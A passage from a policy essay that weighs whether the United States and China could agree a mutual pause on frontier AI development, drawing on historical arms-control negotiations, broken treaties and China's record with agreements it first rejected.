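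American companies could also slow down without stopping, by using less compute to train new models. IFP estimates that halving this compute would eventually shorten their lead by about three months, or perhaps less if distillation also became less useful to China. Or companies could finish models on schedule but delay their release for safety tests. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real lead and perhaps widen it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But a delayed release isn't a pause in development, and it doesn't reduce the dangers of a model used inside the laboratory.

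These estimates suggest that the United States could slow down for some months, or work at half speed for a year, and probably stay ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay is far too short to change that. The second premise is much stronger when applied to a complete halt of a year or more, and is probably true of one with no end date, since Chinese chip-makers would also have time to catch up.

### Is being overtaken worse?

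Those who accept the third premise fear that a Chinese lead in very powerful AI could be permanent. The Communist Party could use it to perfect surveillance at home and coerce Taiwan and others abroad, and no election would remove the people in charge. They also point out that even if the United States paused alone, a Chinese laboratory could still lose control of its models. American companies at least face a free press, courts and employees who can speak out. The premise is automatically true for anyone who thinks the danger is a hoax, as Trump says he does.

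People who reject the premise reply that if nobody can control a superintelligent system, it hardly matters which country builds it. Racing also makes every developer less careful. They add that a lead of a few months can be lost, that China would still face American nuclear weapons, and that an American government or company with unchallengeable AI would be dangerous too. Some suspect that the Chinese Communist Party is so determined to prevent any rival power that it would quickly shut down an AI it couldn't control. But officials in authoritarian states have reason to hide bad news from their superiors, so a quick shutdown is hardly something to rely on.

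An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a year-long American halt would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 3 percentage points and raise the chance of lasting Chinese dominance by 10. Racing would then be better only if dominance were more than 30% as bad as catastrophe. Suppose instead that a six-month slowdown would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 point and raise the chance of dominance by 1 point. Racing would then be better only if dominance were worse than catastrophe. Someone can therefore accept the third premise for a long halt but reject it for a short slowdown.

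### What the argument shows about a mutual pause

If all three premises are true, the United States should not stop for so long that China overtakes it. That counts against Lifland's plan to stop first and negotiate afterwards, unless American companies restarted in time. The premises would still allow a slowdown short enough to preserve the lead, or an offer of a pause that begins only when China's does.

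If China refused an offer of that kind, the United States would be in almost the same position as before. It would lose some officials' time, and perhaps a little momentum if companies held back in expectation of a deal. It would lose more if Washington relaxed export controls before getting an answer, or if Beijing prolonged the talks while its laboratories caught up, so an offer would need a deadline. Washington would learn more even from China's refusal of an official offer on equal terms than from anything Beijing has said so far.

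A Chinese official can make the same argument with the countries reversed. The first premise looks stronger from Beijing than from Washington, because Trump has publicly vowed to oppose any limit. The second is also stronger, because China is already behind and would immediately fall further behind if it stopped alone. But the argument assumes that the other side keeps going, so it gives neither government a reason to reject a mutual pause.

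An opponent of a mutual pause has to replace the first premise with the claim that China would accept and then cheat, and the second with the claim that China could overtake the United States before anyone noticed. On the figures above, a secret Chinese programme that began on the first day of the pause would need about seven months to catch up at full speed, and longer if it had to hide its chips or work without new American models to follow. The American lead would protect a mutual pause only if inspectors could find such a programme well within that time.

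## Arms agreements with reluctant rivals, and those that were broken

If China refused a pause and later signed one, or signed one and then broke it, either would have precedents in earlier arms agreements. The older cases are useful because archives and memoirs now show what some of the refusing governments thought in private, while nobody outside Beijing can yet say what China's leaders privately think.

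### Japan's demand for a larger navy

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building battleships and battlecruisers for ten years and scrap many of those they had. Japan would keep 6 tons for every 10 that the United States and Britain each kept. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the proposal in principle but soon insisted that Japan's defence absolutely required a ratio of 10:7.

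American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, describes the instructions they intercepted on 28 November. Tokyo told its delegates to avoid any clash with the Americans and the British. They were to ask for 10:7, fall back on 10:6.5 if necessary, and then settle for 10:6 if Japan could keep its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers limited their Pacific fortifications. Tokyo listed Hughes's original terms as a fourth plan, to be avoided if possible.

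Meanwhile the Japanese government was building public support for the 10:7 ratio. In a cable of early December it told the delegates that it had "guided certain suitable Japanese newspapers" towards the demand, and that it could not control opinion much longer. An American who judged Japan's position from those newspapers would have thought it much firmer than it was. Anyone who judges from *Global Times* what Beijing would sign may be making the same mistake.

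Kato warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, a naval race would leave Japan with less than the 60% it was rejecting. Senior naval officers agreed. "It is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically," they wrote, in a message quoted by Costlow (2022), an analyst sceptical of arms control. Around 10 December, Tokyo accepted 10:6 in return for a freeze on fortifications in the Philippines, Guam and some other islands. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*.

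Hughes gave up little by agreeing to the freeze, because Congress was almost certain not to fund those fortifications anyway. According to a U.S. Army account, knowing Japan's lowest acceptable ratio put the Americans in a powerful position. Markle thinks the cables mainly confirmed a plan that Hughes had already made. Hughes also had a good source besides the decoded cables. Warren, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, reported from talks with the foreign minister that Tokyo would yield on the ratio as part of a wider Pacific settlement.

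Japan's demand for a 10:7 ratio was an opening bid, which makes it the best precedent for the idea that a government that says no may be bargaining. The case also shows that a country can accept second place when it expects a race to leave it further behind. But Kato accepted limits in principle from the start and argued only about the number, whereas Beijing has accepted no limit on frontier models.

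The three navies kept to the limits on battleships as long as the treaty lasted. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of these ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The three countries then competed in cruisers and submarines, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, and Japan built heavy cruisers that were faster and better armed than the American ones.

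### Inspections and the test ban

The Soviet Union had been calling for an end to nuclear tests since the mid-1950s, so its dispute with Washington was over inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that in the early 1960s they usually asked for 20 visits a year. They later came down to between eight and ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Khrushchev, who had opposed all inspections, wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that he would allow two or three, but no more.

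By then the two governments' positions differed by perhaps two inspection visits a year, but they still failed to agree. Khrushchev said at the time that the inspectors would be spies. In his memoirs he gave another reason, that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The American demands rested partly on new data that wrongly suggested underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than scientists had thought.

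In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and the negotiators finished in 12 days.

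The United States proposed this limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it until late spring 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had alarmed both governments, and Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech. The chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, also thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was preparing to test its own nuclear bomb.

Khrushchev therefore accepted the limited ban without ever agreeing to inspectors. The two superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, although radioactive gas from their underground tests sometimes drifted across borders. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that State Department officials regarded some Soviet leaks as "technical violations", but that by a "gentlemen's agreement" neither side complained in public. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the development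 of new weapons, because both countries tested underground. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a pause that covered only training runs too large to hide. Developers could respond by putting more effort into small experiments and better algorithms.

### Missile defence

In February 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told reporters in London that missile defences saved lives and did not cause the arms race. President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought such defences would worsen the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. They pressed Kosygin for talks when he visited Glassboro, New Jersey, that June.

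*Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, the American record of the meeting, shows that Kosygin refused to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems alone. He would agree with McNamara if the talks covered "the entire complex" of offensive and defensive weapons. Johnson and McNamara replied that they wanted to discuss both, but Kosygin still gave no date for talks and said he saw little chance of disarmament while the Vietnam War continued.

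Part of the reason may have been that the Soviet government was still undecided. That August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, indicated to an American official that his government had debated missile defence at length, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (1967). The Soviet military was apparently resisting a deal. In July 1968 the two governments agreed to hold talks, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until late 1969.

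By then the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in the number of long-range missiles, and the Americans had begun their own missile defence system, Safeguard. The Soviets now proposed to limit defences alone, which Kosygin had refused to do in 1967, and the Americans insisted on including offensive missiles. The Soviets also dropped their objection about Vietnam. Their leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, less than three weeks after President Nixon had mined North Vietnam's harbours.

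The American position had changed just as much. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger originally wanted a limited missile defence, not sharp restrictions, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, admits that Congress would not have paid for the full Safeguard system. The notes add that the agreements did "not affect the things we are doing", which included putting several warheads on each missile.

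The ABM Treaty allowed each country two small defended sites, later reduced to one. A separate agreement froze some kinds of offensive missile launcher for five years, but each side added thousands of warheads over the following decade. By 2000 Russian officials called the ABM Treaty "the cornerstone of strategic stability" and claimed that this had always been their position, but the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) points out that their attitude had changed several times in recent years.

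### The walkout of 1983

In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the medium-range missiles it had aimed there. Moscow refused, as many people in Washington had expected. The following summer the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise during a walk in the Swiss woods, but both governments rejected it. When the first American missiles reached West Germany in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

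The Soviet Union agreed in January 1985 to return to talks, two months before Mikhail Gorbachev became leader. Gorbachev at first refused to sign anything unless Reagan limited US research on missile defence. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and in December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

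Each country let the other's inspectors watch the destruction, make visits at short notice and live beside one of its missile factories for 13 years. The United States had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere, but asked for less once the Soviet Union seemed ready to agree. American intelligence agencies and arms companies did not want Soviet officials walking around their sites.

Costlow credits the treaty to Gorbachev's rise, because Reagan's approach hardly changed between 1983 and 1987. Reagan's supporters credit the American missiles, without which Moscow would have had much less reason to give up its own. Both were probably necessary. The missiles gave Reagan something to trade, but Gorbachev's predecessors had faced the same missiles without accepting his terms. In 1984, an American official could reasonably have concluded that Moscow would never allow inspectors into its missile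 bases, but Moscow agreed to let them in within four years.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The authority would inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union that states should first ban and destroy the bombs, then discuss controls. In December, a United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

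Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later. Historians generally doubt that he would have given up the project on any terms. The secret project was much better evidence of what he wanted than his rejection of Baruch's plan, because a Soviet government that cared much less about having a bomb might well have rejected the plan too. It would have let the Americans keep their monopoly for an unspecified period while Soviet laboratories submitted to inspection, and the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch presented the plan.

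### How agreements ended

Some governments left their agreements openly, and others stayed in and cheated. In a pause, a rival could respond at once to an open exit but would have to detect cheating first.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 while they negotiated. This moratorium consisted only of parallel promises, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it had carried out three tests by 5 September. A Soviet negotiator later explained that his country could not let the Americans keep their lead. The Americans tested underground within weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962, partly because Kennedy hesitated. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

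A moratorium on AI training that rested only on announcements would have the same weakness. A country planning to leave could prepare in secret and choose its moment, and the country that was behind would have the same motive to do so as the Soviet Union had.

Japan left the naval limits with much more warning. Its chief of naval staff had tried to appeal to the Emperor to block a further treaty in 1930, which limited Japan's cruisers, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Nationalists came to see the ratios as a humiliation for Japan. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the 1922 treaty required. Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish ratios but did not intend to enlarge its navy. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship yet built.

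An American telegram of the time, published by the Office of the Historian, acknowledged that Japan had "a legal right" to leave and said its actual offence was breaking a different treaty. The notice period could have given Britain and the United States time to prepare, but both rearmed slowly. Costlow argues that the treaty Japan left had encouraged this slowness by making British and American politicians expect further limits.

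The Soviet Union at first refused to ban biological weapons unless the same treaty covered chemical ones. It dropped this condition in 1971, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention has no inspectors. An accidental release of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's directors, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their old laboratories in 1991.

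The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, so that they could not easily guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge one, the Krasnoyarsk radar, under construction deep inside Siberia. Moscow claimed it was for tracking spacecraft, but in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union agreed to tear down the radar.

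In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, and American officials later said the tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied the accusation. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so neither country had the right to inspect the other's sites. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

In each of these three cases, the violation took years to discover or establish. The last section estimated that a secret Chinese AI programme would need about seven months to catch up during a pause, so inspectors would have to expose it far faster.

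Russians and Chinese can also point to arms limits that the United States gave up. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002, as the treaty's terms allowed, because it wanted a national missile defence. New START was the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, Trump declined President Putin's offer to keep to its main limits for another year. Trump said he wanted a new arrangement that included China.

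### The cases compared

| Proposal | First answer | What changed | Time to signature | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval ratio, 1921 | Japan wanted 10:7 | It got a freeze on Pacific bases | 3 months | Japan complied on battleships, then gave notice |
| Test ban, 1958 | Moscow resisted inspectors | Negotiators left out underground tests | 5 years | Both mostly complied and tested underground |
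| Missile defence, 1967 | Moscow refused to limit defence alone | Soviet missiles caught up and America began its own defence | 5 years | Moscow built an illegal radar, and America left in 2002 |
| Biological weapons, 1968 | Moscow wanted chemical weapons included | Moscow dropped the condition | 4 years | Moscow cheated on a huge scale |
| Missiles in Europe, 1981 | Moscow refused and walked out | America deployed missiles and Gorbachev took power | 6 years | Both complied for about 20 years, then Russia cheated |
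| Atomic control, 1946 | Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first | Nothing | Never | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |

In five of the six cases the reluctant government eventually signed an agreement. But these cases are famous largely because they ended in treaties, so they don't show that China has a five-in-six chance of signing a pause. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman start from the observation that rivals have seldom agreed to limit their arms. Most failed proposals are obscure. From 1973 to 1989, for example, NATO and the Soviet bloc held talks in Vienna on reducing their armies in central Europe but never signed a treaty.

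The count also depends on when someone makes it. Moscow rejected Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal to let each side photograph the other from the air in 1955, but Russia signed a similar treaty in 1992. A historian writing in 1990 would have counted the refusal as final. But a concession that takes 37 years is of little use to anyone who wants to pause AI in 2027. Most of the successful negotiations took four to six years. Only the naval treaty was quick, and its parties were short of money and had agreed on the principle at the start.

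### What the parties gave up

Several of these treaties required little. The 1963 treaty let both sides keep testing underground, and when the 1972 treaty limited missile defences, neither side had one that could stop a large attack. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996) that states usually comply with treaties because the ones they sign require little more than they would have done anyway, and that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Costlow similarly argues that arms control mostly ratifies decisions that governments have already made. He notes that Kato had wanted to scrap his own building programme because Japan couldn't afford it.

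This explanation fits the naval treaty and the INF Treaty less well. Battleships were the main measure of sea power in 1921, and the United States scrapped some already under construction. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed modern, working missiles. Rivals can therefore limit weapons they value. However, all three naval powers were under pressure to save money in 1921, and both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons in 1987.

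A mutual pause in frontier AI would probably require both countries to give up more than most of these treaties did. Both governments expect AI to bring economic growth and military power, and American and Chinese companies are eager to keep spending on it. A limit on one dangerous use, such as letting AI systems build their successors without supervision, would be more like the test ban. It would be easier to sign than a pause, but developers would have more ways to defeat its purpose.

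### Parity and new leaders

Another common view is that a country accepts limits only after it has caught up. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan when it had no bomb and signed the ABM Treaty when it had more long-range missiles than the United States. If China behaves the same way, it will not agree to a pause while its best models are several months behind American ones.

But Japan signed when it was behind, and Khrushchev signed the test ban in 1963, when the Americans had far more missiles. Japan expected to fall further behind without a treaty, and the test ban still let Khrushchev improve his weapons. Being behind seems to matter less than what a government expects to happen if it refuses.

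The INF Treaty also required a new Soviet leader, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to persuade current leaders. Xi has led China since 2012 and has given no sign of leaving. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a change of leader is easier to foresee in the United States. The other treaties did not require a new leader in the country that had refused. Japan changed its answer within weeks under the same government, Khrushchev reversed himself on the limited ban, and Kosygin was still premier in 1972.

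### Whether treaties change what states do

A state that keeps a treaty might have behaved the same way without it. Political scientists have tried to measure how much difference treaties make, most often for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But Iraq and Libya ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were members.

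A simple comparison of members with non-members would be misleading. Imagine 100 states, of which 20 want a bomb. Four of those 20 join the treaty, along with 76 of the other 80. Suppose half of the states that want a bomb start a programme, whether or not they have joined, and no other state does. Then two of the 80 members have programmes, or 2.5%, compared with eight of the 20 non-members, or 40%. The treaty seems to cut the risk by a factor of 16, although in this example it has no effect.

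Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016). They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to join such agreements, then compared members of the NPT with non-members that had seemed similarly likely to join. The members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu think the treaty works partly by giving states information about one another, which makes cheating riskier, and partly through domestic politics.

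Their result is open to question. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites their own summary of 13 quantitative studies, which reached differing conclusions, and asks whether anyone can identify the treaty's effect from such data. Nearly every state has joined, few have ever tried to build a bomb, and holdouts such as India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out largely because they wanted one. Researchers can adjust for how readily a state joins treaties in general, but not for nuclear ambitions it kept secret.

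There is a similar dispute about economic agreements. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad mostly kept to it. In "Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?" (2005), Jana von Stein argued that much of this compliance arose because governments that already intended to keep their payments free were the most likely to accept the rule.

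Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is still the best statistical evidence here that an arms treaty can change behaviour, and it gives some support to the idea that an AI pact could too. But the NPT let five countries, including the United States and China, keep their nuclear weapons while barring the other members from having them. The equivalent for AI would be a treaty that left American and Chinese companies free to build frontier models and stopped everyone else. The study doesn't address whether the two leading countries would restrain themselves.

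## China's record with agreements it first rejected

China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for two decades before joining it in 1992. It also denounced the 1963 test ban, then signed a much stricter one in 1996. These reversals are good evidence that China sometimes accepts limits on its own power. But it has refused for years to negotiate any cap on its nuclear arsenal.

### The treaties China denounced and later accepted

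When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the limited test ban in the summer of 1963, China was about a year from its first nuclear explosion. Chinese radio called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot", according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. The charge was partly true, since Kennedy and Khrushchev both hoped to isolate China. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Premier Zhou Enlai responded on 2 August by writing to every head of government to propose a conference on destroying all nuclear weapons.

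China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. That day the Chinese government (1964) called the test ban treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". In June 1966 the *People's Daily* said that China would not join the treaty or any disarmament conference under any circumstances (New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*). It was responding to an American ambassador who had asked whether China would consider a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Beijing was therefore rejecting an official approach, whereas nobody is known to have officially approached it about pausing AI.

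That refusal lasted 14 years. In 1980 China took its seat at the disarmament conference in Geneva and carried out its last nuclear test in the atmosphere. By then it had done more than 20 such tests and had learned to test underground. In 1986 it announced that it would not resume atmospheric tests. China never signed the 1963 treaty but, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, it now keeps to the terms.

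Beijing attacked the NPT as a superpower plot to keep a monopoly on the bomb. The treaty counts any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, so China could join without giving up its own weapons. It did have to stop helping other countries get them. American officials believe China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty. Beijing made the same announcement two months later.

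China accepted more demanding terms in 1997, when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention requires members to destroy all their chemical weapons and open commercial chemical plants to routine inspection. China declared that it had dismantled a small past weapons programme. It ratified the convention despite a recent reason to distrust American accusations. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none, but the United States refused to apologise.

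The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. China said in October 1993 that it wanted such a treaty no later than 1996, then carried out six more tests before signing one. China's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) announced the test of 8 June 1996 and also promised to work for a treaty within the year. China carried out the last test on 29 July and signed the treaty in September, on the first day it could. It was the second country to sign, after the United States.

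*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, which is sympathetic to Beijing, says that China held out on two points near the end of the talks. It feared that other countries would abuse on-site inspections, and it wanted the treaty to take effect only after every state capable of testing had joined. It got most of what it wanted. An inspection needs 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member executive council, and 44 named countries must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. Nine of them, including China and the United States, have still not ratified, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation that monitors tests.

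China has acknowledged no nuclear test since 1996. It had carried out 45 by then, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and a test ban makes it hard for the country with less data to catch up in warhead design. The ban is therefore the closest China has come to accepting a freeze while it was behind. But it waited until it had finished a series of tests that outside analysts think gave it smaller warheads for its newer missiles.

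### Why China changed its position

The simplest explanation is that China's interests changed. Mao's China was poor, isolated and without a reliable bomb. By the 1990s it had a nuclear deterrent and an economy that depended on foreign trade, and it did not want more nuclear-armed neighbours. This explains well why China joined the NPT, but less well why it signed the test ban, which preserved a large American advantage and which parts of the Chinese military disliked.

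In *Reluctant Restraint*, a study of China's policy on the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, Medeiros argues that American diplomacy had a "significant and enduring role" in shaping that policy. The United States used penalties and rewards, and over time American officials also persuaded Chinese officials that selling dangerous technology could hurt China.

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston puts more weight on standing and on contact with foreigners. His book *Social States* follows Chinese diplomats through security institutions between 1980 and 2000 and describes three processes. Newcomers copied the routines of the institutions they joined (mimicking). Diplomats wanted praise and feared China would be shamed for blocking an agreement (social influence). Some came to believe the arguments for arms control (persuasion). In a French review of the book, Ambrosetti (2009)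 describes the puzzle as a rising power accepting new constraints that did nothing to increase its relative power.

The test ban is Johnston's best example. By mid-1996 the other four recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing and most of the developing world wanted a treaty. In June China gave up its demand for an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. It may have done so because it feared isolation, but it may instead have decided that the exception had little practical value.

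Arms control expertise also grew inside China. Its weapons scientists began meeting regularly with American colleagues in the 1980s, and the foreign ministry set up an arms control department in 1997. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (*The China Quarterly*, 2000) looks at how foreign pressure and these domestic institutions together shaped policy. The experts probably had more influence on how China negotiated than on whether it accepted a limit, because they could not overrule the leaders or the army.

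These accounts lead to different advice on AI. If Medeiros is right, Washington would need to make a direct offer that includes something China wants, such as chips. If Johnston is right, it matters more that other countries, especially developing ones, support a pause and that China would stand out if it refused. The United States had already stopped nuclear testing in 1996, but in 2026 Trump himself rejects limits on AI, so a Chinese refusal would hardly isolate Beijing.

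### Promises about exports

Medeiros's account fits the export pledges best, because China made nearly all of them in return for something specific.

| Year | What China promised | What Washington did in return | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | To follow international guidelines on missile exports | Lifted sanctions | Missile parts went to Pakistan, and sanctions returned in 1993 |
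| 1994 | To stop exporting missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | Lifted sanctions | Help to Pakistan's missile programme continued |
| 1996 | Not to help nuclear facilities that lack international inspection | Dropped the threat of sanctions over magnets sold to Pakistan | No proven breach, though the CIA could not rule out further contacts |
| 1997 | To start no new nuclear projects in Iran | Let American companies sell China reactors | China cancelled a uranium plant in Iran |
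| 2000 | Not to help any country build nuclear-capable missiles | Waived sanctions for past sales | New sanctions in 2001, then a Chinese export law in 2002 |

China kept its narrow nuclear promises better than its broad promises about missiles. A uranium plant is large, and it is clear what counts as building one. Help with missiles is harder to define because it can include a shipment of steel or a visiting engineer, and American and Chinese officials argued for years about what the missile promises covered. China could also blame private traders. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman, with using front companies to sell missile parts to Iran, and Beijing objected to the sanctions against him.

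American plans for missile defence also made China less willing to limit its missile exports. Medeiros (2001) called these plans the central security dispute between the two countries. Chinese officials saw little reason to restrict exports for Washington's sake while the United States was working on ways to neutralise China's own missiles.

These pledges restricted what China sold but not what it built for itself. An AI agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would resemble these pledges much more than a pause would.

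### Cyber theft and the Spratly Islands

Xi Jinping made two of China's most disputed commitments on the same day, 25 September 2015, beside President Obama at the White House.

The two leaders agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to benefit its companies. The agreement did not ban spying for national security. The American security company FireEye was tracking 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. In a 2016 report, *Red Line Drawn*, it found that their successful break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

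Most of that fall came before the agreement. FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and while Xi was reorganising the army and punishing corruption. The Obama administration was also preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. The agreement may have kept the numbers low, but we can't tell from FireEye's counts whether it did. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect, particularly as work passed from the army to the more skilful Ministry of State Security.

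In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was now well outside the terms of the agreement, though he acknowledged that attacks had dropped sharply after 2015. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from dozens of technology companies on behalf of Chinese intelligence. China denied all the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from complying. If Joyce was right, China kept its promise for at most about three years.

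That day, Xi also said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it was turning reefs into artificial islands with runways. Satellite images published in December 2016 showed anti-aircraft guns on all seven Chinese outposts there, and in 2018 American officials reported missiles on three of them.

American officials often cite this as a broken promise. Chinese officials say that the weapons are defensive and that American naval patrols militarised the area. Xi had stated an intention aloud, without defining "militarization" or signing anything, so Beijing could dispute that it had promised anything. Still, a listener in 2015 would have expected no missiles. The November 2026 understanding on military AI is also unwritten, so it could be disputed in the same way.

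### The alleged nuclear test of 2020

In February 2026 the State Department accused China of breaking the test ban as well. Thomas DiNanno, the under-secretary for arms control, told the Geneva disarmament conference that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. He said it had hidden the blast by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

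The main public evidence is a tremor of magnitude 2.75. A station in Kazakhstan recorded it from about 450 miles away, and an American official said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). Independent experts were much less sure:

- The CTBTO found two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Its network reliably identifies explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these were far smaller, so it could not say what had caused them.
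- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, thought the waves could fit an explosion but also an earthquake, and would neither confirm nor refute the charge.
- CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in pictures from around that date.

A hidden nuclear test is physically possible. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a scientific report that found a blast in rock can be muffled by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton blast would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. Tests of that size could help China check new designs for compact weapons, on which it has less data than the United States.

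China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that the CTBTO's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the charge is groundless (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Li Song Firmly Refutes U.S. Accusation* (2026)). The statement doesn't show this, because the CTBTO's monitoring network was not designed to identify such small explosions. Li also accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Trump had ordered new American tests the previous October, so Washington had a motive to exaggerate.

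The public evidence does not prove the charge. In September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its methods of detecting muffled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment*. The United States made the accusation more than five years after the alleged test, a delay that would be far too long for policing an AI pause.

### The nuclear limits China still refuses

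The United States has been trying since Trump's first term to bring China into nuclear talks with Russia. On 22 June 2020, the day of the alleged test, American negotiators in Vienna put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs to show that China had stayed away. A few weeks later a Chinese official, Fu Cong, said that China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its nuclear arsenal to China's level.

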